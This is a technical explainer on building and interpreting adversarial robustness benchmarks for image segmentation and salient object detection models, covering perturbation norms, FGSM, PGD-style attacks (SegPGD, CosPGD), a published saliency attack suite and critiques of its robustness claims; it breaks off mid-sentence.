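# Constructing adversarial robustness benchmarks for segmentation and saliency models

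## Segmentation models, saliency models and the parts of a robustness test

Semantic segmentation models assign one of a fixed set of classes to every pixel of an image. Saliency models mark the parts of an image that stand out to a human viewer, without assigning classes. Changes to pixel values too small for a person to notice can make the output of either kind of model badly wrong, a weakness researchers first found in image classifiers. A robustness benchmark measures how far the output degrades under such changes. Its makers alter images from a public dataset with known attacks or noise, run the models on the altered images, and score the outputs against the human annotations of the originals.

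### What the models take in and put out

A segmentation model takes in a colour image, an H × W × 3 array (height, width, and the red, green and blue values), and outputs an H × W × C array, where C is the number of classes. The C numbers at each pixel form a probability distribution, and the most probable class becomes that pixel's label. Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs from the internet, has 21 classes including "background". Cityscapes, a dataset of road scenes from car-mounted cameras, has 19. Most of the robustness literature uses one or both datasets.

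A model for salient object detection takes in the same array and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, high where the pixel belongs to an object that stands out. The annotation is a mask of zeros and ones. The task grew out of fixation prediction, an older problem from psychology in which a model produces a heat map of where people look. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2019) explain in *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era* that fixation models predict sparse eye positions, while salient object detectors aim to find whole objects with precise boundaries. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a segmentation model should label the dog's pixels "dog", a salient object detector should fill in the dog's whole outline, and a fixation model will probably put a hot spot on its head. People also use the term "saliency map" for something different, a map that helps explain a classifier's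 decision by highlighting the pixels that influenced it.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose so that a model's output becomes wrong. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give the definition for a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y. A perturbation δ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta$$

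The set Δ contains the allowed changes. Without this limit, replacing the cat with a bus would count as fooling a cat classifier. Researchers choose Δ so that the true label stays the same. Usually it contains every perturbation whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

Measuring the size of the change an attack makes to an image requires a norm. For example, if an attack changes the pixel values of a three-pixel greyscale image from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 150 and 196, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the change is (3, 0, −4).

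- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 4.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels: 2.

An L-infinity budget lets an attack change every pixel slightly, while an L0 budget lets it change a few pixels by any amount. An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change, which the attack can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few.

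The L-infinity and L2 norms also depend on the pixel scale. If the values run from 0 to 1, the same perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 4/255 (about 0.016) and an L2 norm of about 0.020, while the L0 norm is still 2. The most common L-infinity budget, eight grey levels, therefore appears as 8/255 in some papers and as 8 in others.

The effect of an L2 budget also depends on image size. RobustBench allows an L2 perturbation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Spread evenly, that is 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3 grey levels per value. On a colour image of 1024 × 512 pixels, which has about 1.57 million values, the same budget is only a tenth of a grey level per value. An L2 budget chosen for small images therefore has to be rescaled for large ones, whereas an L-infinity budget of 8/255 puts the same limit on each value at any size.

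A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model that it is meant to fool. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2018), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

Here L is the loss, which is large when the output is far from the label y. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves the value by the full ε in that direction. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong output counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step, which moves the output towards it. Arnab and colleagues chose the class with the lowest predicted probability as the target.

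A black-box attack doesn't use the model's internals. The attacker can query the model and watch its outputs, or compute adversarial examples on another model and hope they also work on the target. The effect of one model's adversarial examples on another is called transfer, and it varies greatly. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues attacked FCN-VGG, an early segmentation network that reuses the layers of a classifier named VGG. Its mIoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions and is at best 100, fell from 65.49 to 4.09. The same perturbations lowered the mIoU of another segmentation network with VGG layers from 70.72 to 45.16, and that of a third network, with layers from the newer ResNet-101, only from 76.11 to 73.98.

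### Why noise is a different test

Many suites contain both random noise and attacks, which both change pixel values. Noise samples a model's typical behaviour near an image, while an attack searches for the worst behaviour within the budget. In high dimensions, typical and worst-case behaviour differ greatly.

The geometry is simplest for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. If the plane lies at distance r from the image, an attack that moves straight towards it needs a perturbation of length r. A random direction in d dimensions is almost parallel to the plane. Only about 1/√d of its length points towards the boundary, so random noise needs a length of roughly √d · r. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this and extends it to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too sharply. For a 1024 × 512 colour image,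 √d is about 1,250, but the constants are loose. For a linear example with d = 2500, where √d is 50, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a factor of at least 15. An attack restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions still does much better than noise, since it needs only ten times the minimal perturbation.

Those theorems concern classifiers, but Xie and colleagues ran essentially the same comparison on segmentation. They shuffled the rows and columns of their adversarial perturbations, which preserves the L-infinity, L2 and L0 norms and destroys only the arrangement. FCN-VGG scored 65.49 on clean images, 4.09 under the attack and 65.47 with the shuffled perturbations.

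Saliency models behave similarly. Wang and colleagues tested three deep models on 1,800 images and scored them with the maximum F-measure, on which 1 is perfect. Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 lowered their scores by 0.014 to 0.050, while an adversarial attack lowered them by 0.55 to 0.60. If the variance refers to a 0–1 pixel scale, as such figures normally do, the root-mean-square size of the noise was nearly fifty times that of the adversarial perturbation.

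So a good score under noise is very weak evidence of robustness to attacks. RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for average accuracy over many corruptions and worst-case accuracy under attack. Worst-case accuracy can only be estimated, because finding the worst perturbation is computationally intractable for realistic networks. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so its results are upper bounds on robustness. A weak attack, or a strong one with a badly chosen step size, makes a model look more robust than it is. Certification methods give lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value.

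### Half a million decisions per image

An attacker has to change only one decision per image to fool a classifier, whereas a segmentation model makes one for every pixel, or 524,288 on a 1024 × 512 image. Xie and colleagues treat every pixel as a separate target and sum the losses, but the attack still has only one perturbation for all the pixels. Each input value affects the output at many pixels, so a change that flips one region can push its neighbour back towards the correct label. Croce, Singh and Hein, in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, found that segmentation brings its own difficulties and that earlier attack methods can overestimate robustness as a result.

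An attack on a segmentation model can also succeed partially. For classifiers, robust accuracy is the fraction of images on which the model stays correct under every allowed perturbation. For segmentation, the benchmark's designers have to choose how to measure success. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) describes the two common methods. One is to find the smallest perturbation that makes a chosen share of the pixel labels wrong, such as 99%. The other is to fix the perturbation budget, do as much damage as possible within it and report the model's remaining performance.

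How much damage an attack does depends on the score. Suppose one attack on a street scene relabels 60% of the pixels, all of them road and sky, and another relabels only the 5% that show pedestrians. By pixel accuracy, the first attack is far stronger, but it might not be by a score that gives each class equal weight. Halmosi and colleagues run ten attacks on an image and pick the most damaging result separately for each score. Saliency maps have the same ambiguity. An attack that lowers the predicted values on an object from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 0.3 to the absolute error at each of those pixels, but thresholding the map at 0.5 still gives the same mask.

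### From source image to reported number

Robustness suites for these models all follow roughly the same chain of steps. Arnab and colleagues' study serves as an example.

1. Choose images. They used 346 images from Pascal VOC and 500 from Cityscapes, all from the validation sets.
2. Resize. They halved the Cityscapes images from 2048 × 1024 to 1024 × 512, because some models ran out of memory at full size.
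3. Perturb. They ran FGSM and three variants of it, at eight L-infinity budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.
4. Store the perturbed images, or pass them straight to the model. The smallest budget shows why this counts as a step. A change of 0.25 turns a pixel value of 100 into 100.25, which an ordinary image file rounds back to 100. Every model nevertheless lost at least 9% of its score at this budget, so the perturbations must have reached the models unrounded.
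5. Predict. They ran each network as its makers had trained it, with no extra post-processing.
6. Score the output against the annotation, in their case by intersection over union (IoU).
7. Aggregate. They computed IoU over the whole dataset and divided it by the clean value. A model that drops from 70 to 35 then gets the same 50% as one that drops from 40 to 20.

The fourth step separates two designs. A stored suite is a set of perturbed images that its makers distribute, the same for every model. A per-model attack computes new perturbations against each model under test. Stored suites take little compute and are easy to reproduce, since users need no gradients and everyone scores identical inputs. They work well for changes that do not depend on a model. For example, *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) scores segmentation models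 on two sets of edited photographs, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA. Its baseline is the original images after a pass through the same image generator, so that the generator's artefacts do not count against the models.

Adversarial perturbations depend on the model they were made for, so a stored suite of them can rank models differently depending on which model that was. The transfer results of Xie and colleagues show this for FCN-VGG and FCN-Alex, a related model with layers from the classifier AlexNet. On a suite of their perturbations for FCN-Alex, FCN-Alex would score 3.98 and FCN-VGG 64.82. On a suite made for FCN-VGG, FCN-Alex would score 46.21 and FCN-VGG 4.09. Each suite would make the model it wasn't made for look like the robust one. Attacking each model with its own perturbations gives 3.98 for FCN-Alex and 4.09 for FCN-VGG, which shows that neither is robust.

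### How the benchmarks came about

Xie and colleagues published their study in 2017, using 736 Pascal VOC images for the segmentation part. Around the same time, Fischer and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist on Cityscapes, and Metzen and colleagues found universal perturbations there, which are single patterns that work on many images. Arnab and colleagues compared eight architectures in 2018. PSPNet was the most accurate on clean images but not the most robust, and the 1.5 MB E-Net was about as robust as a network of over 500 MB. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) credits Arnab and colleagues with the first attacks on segmentation, but the other studies came earlier. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) more fairly describes their work as "one of the first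 systematic analyses".

These were one-off studies. Classifiers got a standing benchmark in 2020, when Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, whose leaderboard later grew to more than 120 evaluations. RobustBench fixes the datasets and budgets and runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, against each model. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, and if an outside attack does more damage, they publish that result too. They exclude some kinds of model, such as those with random components or zero gradients, because these designs tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticizes it for lacking ordinary, non-robust models for comparison.

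Nothing similar existed for segmentation until 2025, when *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* presented what it describes as the first unified tools for testing segmentation and object detection models under both attacks and corruptions. The segmentation half covers 76 models on four datasets, with three attacks computed per model and 15 corruptions, for a total of 2,052 evaluations. At the standard budget of 8/255 in L-infinity, nearly every model failed completely, which left almost no differences between models to analyse.

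## A published saliency test suite, step by step

One public benchmark for salient object detection is a stored suite of images, unlike SEMSEGBENCH. *Salient object detection dataset with adversarial attacks* (Olague, Olague and colleagues, 2024) describes 56,387 images from five databases, with twelve perturbations of every test image. Olague (2024) put the files online in August 2024 as *Adversarial Attacks for Salient Object Detection*. The group that built the suite develops brain programming, a non-neural vision method, and had already used these attacks to compare it with neural networks.

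### The photographs

Four of the databases are standard in saliency research. Each pairs photographs of people, animals and everyday objects with masks of the salient object.

| Database | Training images | Test images | Original sizes (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT | 700 | 300 | 324 × 216 to 400 × 300 |
| PASCAL-S | 595 | 255 | 200 × 300 to 375 × 500 |
| ImgSal | 165 | 70 | 480 × 640 |
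| DUTS (selection) | 700 | 300 | 266 × 400 to 400 × 192 |

The suite's 700 and 300 images are random samples from DUTS, which has 10,553 training images and 5,019 test images.

The fifth database, SNPL, is the group's own. It has 250 photographs of snowy plovers, shorebirds of at most 17 cm, on the beaches and mudflats of Baja California's Pacific coast. *Programación cerebral y su robustez contra ataques adversarios* (Pineda Núñez, 2022), a master's thesis on the same line of experiments, explains that the species is threatened, with an estimated 31,000 birds, and that detection algorithms could help to monitor it. These pictures are harder than the standard ones because the bird's size in the frame varies with distance, its plumage is close to the colour of the sand, shells and plants can distract from it, and in many photographs it is partly hidden.

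Olague and colleagues don't state how many of the 250 photographs are test images. They put about 30% of the images they used from each of the other databases into a test set. The same proportion of the 250 would be 75 photographs, which would bring the five test sets to exactly 1,000 images.

### Where 56,387 comes from

Each database has a folder with the original images and copies rescaled to 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks. The attacked test images are in four subfolders, one each for FGSM, patches, the multipixel attack and noise.

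If there is one file per test image and perturbation, the perturbations can't have produced all 56,387 images, although the abstract presents them that way. The four standard test sets have 300 + 255 + 70 + 300 = 925 images, and applying twelve perturbations to each image makes 11,100. Adding 75 plover images makes 12,000, and adding all 250 would make only 14,100, a quarter of the 56,387.

Most of the remaining files are probably unperturbed DUTS images. If the DUTS folder had only the 1,000 selected pictures, the five databases would have 3,335 originals, or 13,340 files with every image and mask in two sizes. Adding the 12,000 attacked images gives 25,340 files, less than half of the 56,387 total. With all 15,572 DUTS images, there would be 17,907 originals, or 35,814 files at two sizes, and 47,814 with the attacked images. Masks may explain the missing 8,573 files, but one mask for every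 image would exceed that number. Olague and colleagues give no count by folder, so I would not trust any exact reconstruction.

 For a benchmark, the size that matters is the roughly 1,000 distinct photographs in the test sets.

### Settings of the twelve perturbations

| Perturbation | Setting | Model used to compute it | Pixels changed at 224 × 224 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM (six sets) | ε = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | PiCANet, a saliency network | nearly all |
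| Large patch | 70 × 70 pixels | ResNet-50, an image classifier | 9.8% |
| Small patch | 50 × 50 pixels | ResNet-50 | 5.0% |
| Multipixel attack | d = 10,000 pixels | not named | 19.9% |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 30 | none | nearly all |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | density not stated | none | unknown |
| Speckle noise | 0.05 or 0.3 | none | nearly all |

The percentages are calculated by dividing 4,900, 2,500 and 10,000 pixels by the 50,176 pixels in a rescaled copy. They apply only if the makers attacked the rescaled copies, which the article does not specify. On a 640 × 480 original from ImgSal, the large patch would cover 1.6% of the image and the multipixel attack would alter 3.3%.

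### FGSM, computed on PiCANet

FGSM works the same way on a saliency model as on a segmentation network, except that the loss measures how far the predicted map is from the true mask. If three entries of the gradient are 0.002, −0.5 and 0.03 and ε is 8, the three pixel values change by +8, −8 and +8, although the second affects the loss far more than the first.

The usual explanation for why this works comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who invented the method. Ibarra-Vazquez, Olague and colleagues (2021) repeat it in *Brain Programming is Immune to Adversarial Attacks*, the same group's study of artwork classifiers. When a perturbation δ is added to an image x, a linear unit with weights w responds with wᵀx + wᵀδ. If every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, wᵀδ equals ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. This sum grows with the number of inputs, even though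 no single input changes by more than ε. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if the weights have an average magnitude of 0.001 and each value changes by 2/255, the response shifts by about 1.2.

Olague and colleagues don't state the pixel scale of ε, but budgets from 2 to 64 only make sense as grey levels between 0 and 255, since even the smallest would exceed the whole range on a 0–1 scale. The perturbation could still be the wrong size if the code added it after normalisation. Many networks take images with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation of around 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. Adding 8/255 after that step would change the picture itself by only about 1.8 grey levels. Anyone with the files can check this by subtracting the unperturbed copy from the ε = 8 image. The largest difference should be 8 if the file format preserved the values.

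The same check is also worth doing at the smallest budgets, because the art study's accuracies at ε = 2 and ε = 4 are identical to two decimals in almost every case, for six classifiers and seven sets of test images. On the validation set of paintings, for example, VGG scored 98.17% on clean images, 89.31% at both ε = 2 and ε = 4, and 32.14% at ε = 8. The two smallest budgets probably produced the same images. If the saliency suite came from the same code, it may have five different FGSM sets instead of six.

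At large budgets, FGSM can overshoot because it takes a single long step along the gradient at the original image. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an accuracy of 43.94% on its own adversarial paintings at ε = 8, 31.82% at 16 and 40.75% at 32. Every perturbation within a budget of 16 is also within a budget of 32, so worst-case accuracy cannot be higher at 32. If a saliency model seems to recover between 32 and 64, the cause is probably a badly aimed attack.

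### Patches made for a classifier

An adversarial patch is a small picture that an attacker pastes into a scene. The training procedure looks for the patch p̂ that makes a classifier f most confident in a chosen wrong class, averaged over many ways of pasting it:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{I, t, l}\,[\log f(y_{target}, A(p, I, l, t))]$$

The function A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation, to the patch and pastes it into image I at location l. Training repeats this with different images, transformations and locations, and adjusts the patch each time. The resulting patch is universal, meaning it works on many images, and an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera.

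Olague and colleagues trained their patches on ResNet-50. They acknowledge that the method is for classifiers and chose it to study transfer. A salient object detector has no target class, so the patches' training objective does not reward a wrong mask. Any damage must come from features that detectors share with classifiers, the patch itself attracting attention, or the patch hiding the object.

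The suite places its patches at random, even on top of the object, so hiding the object is a serious confound. For a 60 × 60 pixel object in the centre of a 224 × 224 image, a random 70 × 70 patch overlaps it about 70% of the time and a 50 × 50 patch about 40%. The suite includes both sizes to test whether performance depends on patch size or on the disturbance as such, but the larger patch also hides more. A plain grey square of the same size in the same place would separate the effect of hiding the object from that of the disturbance, but the suite has no such images.

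### The multipixel attack

This attack is based on the one-pixel attack, with which Su and colleagues fooled three classifiers on 70.97% of their test images. Those images were 32 × 32 pixels, so one pixel was 0.1% of the picture. When Ibarra-Vazquez and colleagues changed one pixel in each of 100 artworks, no prediction changed. Predictions started to change in large numbers only when the attack altered 8,000 to 10,000 pixels.

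The art study chose the pixels by differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's outputs. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions with a new red, green and blue value for each. The algorithm mixes candidates at random, tries the results on the model and keeps the ones that do more damage. With 10,000 pixels, a candidate has 50,000 numbers. The search ran with 50 candidates for 30 generations, or about 1,500 trials, which is very few for a space of this size. Much of the damage may therefore come simply from 10,000 pixels having the wrong colour. A comparison with randomly chosen pixels would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

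For saliency, Olague and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{e(I)} Z(f(I), f(I+e(I))) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e(I)\|_0 \le d$$

Here e(I) is the perturbation and f is the detector. Ibarra-Vazquez and colleagues describe Z only as a statistic of the two outputs. Since the attack minimises Z, it presumably measures how well the saliency maps before and after the change agree. They also call d a small number, although 10,000 pixels are a fifth of the rescaled image. They concede that altering so many pixels defeats the purpose of an unnoticeable attack.

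The larger gap is that the makers don't name f, the model they queried, which even a black-box attack needs. A user therefore can't tell which detector these files attack directly and which they affect only by transfer.

### Three kinds of noise

The Gaussian noise has σ = 30. Olague and colleagues call σ the variance, but their formula treats it as the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 30 means a typical change of 30 grey levels, while a variance of 30 means a typical change of only 5.5. They describe a clearly visible grain, which fits the standard deviation. If σ is the standard deviation, the noise is nearly as large as FGSM at ε = 32, which changes nearly every value by 32. Comparing a model's scores on those two sets then shows how much of the damage comes from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size.

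For salt-and-pepper noise, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pixel becomes 0 if the number is below d/2, becomes the maximum value if it is between d/2 and d, and stays the same if it is above d. The article doesn't give the density d, but it explains that the noise acts on each colour band, which produces coloured dots. If the draws for the three bands are independent, a density of 5% alters about 14% of the pixels. Pineda Núñez describes the same noise as black and white grain, which would come from one draw per pixel and alter only 5% of them.

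Speckle noise multiplies instead of adding. The formula is J = I + m × I, with m drawn from a uniform distribution around zero, so bright pixels change more than dark ones. Olague and colleagues give σ = 0.05 beside the formula and "a variance of 0.3" where they describe how they generated the images. Depending on the reading, the noise varies by a factor of eleven:

| Reading | Standard deviation of m | Largest change to a pixel value of 200, before clipping |
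| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 is the standard deviation | 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.3 multiplies random values between −1 and 1 | 0.17 | 60 |
| 0.05 is the variance | 0.22 | 77 |
| 0.3 is the variance | 0.55 | 190 |

Everyone who uses the stored files as they are gets the same noise. Adding a sixth database with matching noise requires estimating the noise setting from the images.

### Brain programming and its reported immunity

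Brain programming evolves image-processing formulas, each a tree with colour channels at its leaves and operations such as addition, smoothing, thresholding or edge detection at its nodes. The algorithm starts with random formulas, scores them on training images, keeps the best, and produces new ones by swapping and mutating branches. In the art study, it ran for 30 generations with an initial population of 30.

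The formulas fill slots in a fixed structure modelled on the human visual cortex. They turn the image into maps of orientation, colour and shape, while intensity is simply the average of red, green and blue. The program then blurs and shrinks each map in steps and subtracts coarse versions from finer ones, which brings out regions that differ from their surroundings. For saliency, it combines the results into a single map. *Automated Design of Salient Object Detection Algorithms with Brain Programming* (2022) extends this design with a template that combines saliency and segmentation algorithms, and uses evolution to find several of the template's parts.

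The group's robustness claims began with *A Deep Genetic Programming based Methodology for Art Media Classification* (2020), which compared the method with AlexNet on artworks. *Brain Programming and Its Resilience Using a Real-World Database* (Pineda, Olague and colleagues, 2022) moved to saliency and the plover photographs, and used three networks. Pineda Núñez's thesis also uses three, which it names as DHSNet, PiCANet and BASNet. The dataset's companion study, *Adversarial Attacks Assessment of Salient Object Detection via Symbolic Learning* (Olague, Pineda and colleagues, 2023), reports significant losses for all five of the networks it tests, while brain programming "remains unaffected" by even the most intense perturbations.

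The thesis illustrates such losses with individual plover photographs, not averages over a test set. FGSM lowers a network's F-measure from 90% to 50% on one photograph, and a patch lowers it from 60% to 20% on another.

### Whether anyone attacked the method itself

No attack in the published suite is known to have targeted brain programming. FGSM used PiCANet's gradients, the patches came from ResNet-50, and the noise required no model. The multipixel attack could have queried brain programming, but nothing in the article indicates that it did.

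The comparison still has some value. Networks other than PiCANet also met the FGSM files only by transfer, and every model met the same noise. If they lost accuracy and brain programming didn't, it really is less sensitive to those files. The art study shows how little that implies about a direct attack. Here are its accuracies on the validation set of paintings, for FGSM at ε = 8:

| Classifier | Clean | Examples from AlexNet | From VGG | From ResNet-18 | From ResNet-101 |
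| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 97.69 | **83.01** | 97.13 | 96.89 | 97.21 |
| VGG | 98.17 | 97.53 | **32.14** | 97.05 | 96.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.85 | 97.93 | 97.05 | **43.94** | 97.13 |
| ResNet-101 | 98.56 | 98.48 | 98.25 | 98.17 | **55.42** |
| Brain programming | 99.04 | 98.48 | 98.64 | 98.56 | 98.56 |

The bold figures are for networks attacked with their own gradients, and they are 15 to 66 points below the clean scores. On examples from other networks, none of the four loses more than 1.4 points. Brain programming loses about half a point, but its row has no bold figure. At ε = 32 it has an advantage over some of the networks. VGG falls to about 88% on examples from either ResNet, while brain programming stays above 97%.

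Ibarra-Vazquez and colleagues also report that FGSM changed brain programming's results by less than 2%. On a separate test set of paintings, however, they report 100% on clean images and 95.65% at every perturbation budget, regardless of which network generated the adversarial examples. Because the drop is the same for every attack, it is more likely to come from an error in the clean figure than from the perturbations.

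The same study contains better evidence. The group seems to have run the multipixel attack against each classifier separately, since it reports a success rate and a running time for each. The attack changed at most 4% of brain programming's predictions in any category, compared with 20% to 78% for the networks. This supports the claim, but only for one weak search on a classification task.

The design suggests a reason for the resistance and a way around it. The finest map that enters the subtraction step has a quarter of the original width, so each of its values summarises at least 16 pixels. Independent changes of ±8 mostly cancel when averaged, leaving about 2, unless the evolved formulas have amplified them first. An attacker who knew this could raise or lower whole blocks of pixels together, which would move the average by the full 8. Nothing in FGSM on PiCANet favours that pattern.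 Gradients are hard to get from brain programming because thresholding and rounding have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker could query the method many times or replace those steps with smooth approximations.

Olague and colleagues name two limitations of their dataset. They suggest adding real-world images from fields such as medicine and surveillance, because the standard databases, unlike the plover photographs, have ideal image sizes and exposure. They also recommend more types of attack, but consider the present ones "sufficient to demonstrate the robustness" of a detector. That claim is too strong because, although a large drop in performance on these files demonstrates a weakness, a detector with only a small drop could still fail under an attack on the detector itself.

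## Attacks designed for pixel-wise outputs

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step of FGSM with many smaller ones and computes a new gradient after each. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

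The step size is α, and the projection clips every value to within ε of the original. For example, suppose a pixel's original value is 100, ε is 8 and α is 3. If the value has reached 106 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. If the next gradient is negative, the value drops to 105. Most implementations start from the image plus random noise within ±ε.

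The number of attack steps greatly affects measured robustness. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. A value that starts at one end of its allowed range needs six steps to reach the other, so a three-step attack can't reach many of the perturbations in the budget. The paper also reports PGD results on Cityscapes for a PSPNet that had undergone adversarial training, in which adversarial examples are computed during training and the model learns to label them correctly. Its mIoU was 71.28 on clean images, 28.79 after 10 steps, 17.30 after 20, 9.29 after 40 and 3.95 after 100. An evaluation that stopped at 10 steps would have reported about seven times the mIoU that remained at 100.

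Coding errors can do similar harm. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) found that the public attack code for DDC-AT, a robust training method from 2021, assumed pixel values between 0 and 1 when the images used 0 to 255. They therefore consider the published white-box results for DDC-AT incorrect.

### How wrong pixels take over the gradient

PGD comes from image classification, where a higher loss on an image brings it closer to a wrong label, and the job is done once the label flips. For segmentation, the loss is an average of the cross-entropies of all the pixels:

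$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i} L_i, \qquad L_i = -\log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to the correct class at pixel i. The average loss can keep rising without any more wrong labels, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. For example, a pixel that is already wrong, with p_i = 0.05, has a loss of 3.0. Lowering p_i to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6 but doesn't change the predicted mask.

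These useless gains also account for most of the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.95 for the wrong pixel with p = 0.05. PGD takes the sign of the summed gradient, so the larger contribution determines which way an input value moves.

More steps don't always fix this. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, on Pascal VOC with a budget of about 8/255. PGD reduced the mIoU to 8.00 after 5 steps and 6.79 after 40, but it was 7.01 after 100. In their example images, PGD changes most of the predicted labels to one class that is present in the image, and the region that belongs to that class stays correct.

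### DAG and SegPGD

The simplest remedy is to ignore pixels the model already misclassifies, as dense adversary generation (DAG) does (Xie et al., 2017). Each iteration divides the pixels into a set P^T that the model still labels correctly and a set P^F that it misclassifies, then sums the loss only over P^T. The attack stops when every targeted pixel is misclassified or it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

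Gu and colleagues point out the catch. Once a pixel drops out of the loss, nothing keeps it wrong, and later steps aimed at other pixels can push it back to the correct label. Their SegPGD therefore keeps both groups and changes the balance between them:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

T is the number of iterations and t is the current one. In the first iteration, λ is 0 and only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. By the last, λ is almost ½ and correctly and incorrectly classified pixels have nearly equal weight, as in PGD. Apart from minor differences, DAG is the same attack with λ fixed at 0. Gu and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules, which worked about as well as the linear one, and fixed values such as 0.1 or 0.3, which worked less well.

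### One SegPGD step on four pixels

In a simple example, a model with two classes labels a row of four pixels. It labels the first three correctly, giving the correct class probabilities of p = 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, and gets the fourth wrong, with p = 0.05. A pixel's margin is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). Raising any pixel's value by one grey level raises that pixel's own margin by 0.2. Because the model also uses context, raising any of the first three values by one grey level also lowers the fourth pixel's margin by 0.1.

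Suppose this is iteration 3 of 10, with a budget of 8 and a step of 3. Then λ = 2/20 = 0.1, so correct pixels have a weight of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. The first input value affects the losses of pixels 1 and 4. Raising it makes pixel 1 safer, which contributes −0.40 × 0.2 = −0.08 to the gradient, and makes pixel 4 more wrong, which contributes 0.95 × 0.1 = +0.095. PGD adds them as they are, while SegPGD weights them first. (The factor 1/HW doesn't affect the sign.)

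| Input value | PGD gradient | SegPGD gradient | Perturbation before | After PGD | After SegPGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.015 | −0.0625 | −2 | +1 | −5 |
| 2 | +0.055 | −0.0265 | −4 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | +0.075 | −0.0085 | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.190 | −0.0190 | −7 | −8 | −8 |

The fourth value would go to −10, but the projection stops it at −8. The model's probabilities for the correct classes then become:

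| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Mean loss | Wrong pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1 |
| After PGD | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 1 |
| After SegPGD | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 2 |

PGD increases its loss but leaves the three correctly classified pixels safer than before. SegPGD flips the first pixel even though the mean loss goes down. The fourth pixel's probability also rises from 0.05 to 0.10 under SegPGD, which is the danger that Gu and colleagues describe. In iteration 10, λ would be 0.45, and with the same starting probabilities the fourth pixel would again determine the second and third values.

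In published results, SegPGD is stronger than PGD, but the margin varies. On Pascal VOC, 100 steps of PGD lowered the score of a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD examples to 13.89, while SegPGD lowered it to 9.67. For the same network trained on seven-step examples, the scores were 16.97 and 16.20. Counting only correctly classified pixels also strengthens a single-step attack. FGSM lowered a normally trained PSPNet's score from 76.64 to 36.76, and the version that counts only those pixels lowered it to 30.80.

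### CosPGD

SegPGD's weights jump when a pixel crosses the decision boundary. A pixel with p = 0.51 in a two-class problem gets the full weight for correct pixels, and at 0.49 it gets the other one. Agnihotri and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed from one step to the next and found that the change grew over a SegPGD run, which can make the attack oscillate. Their replacement is a smooth weight:

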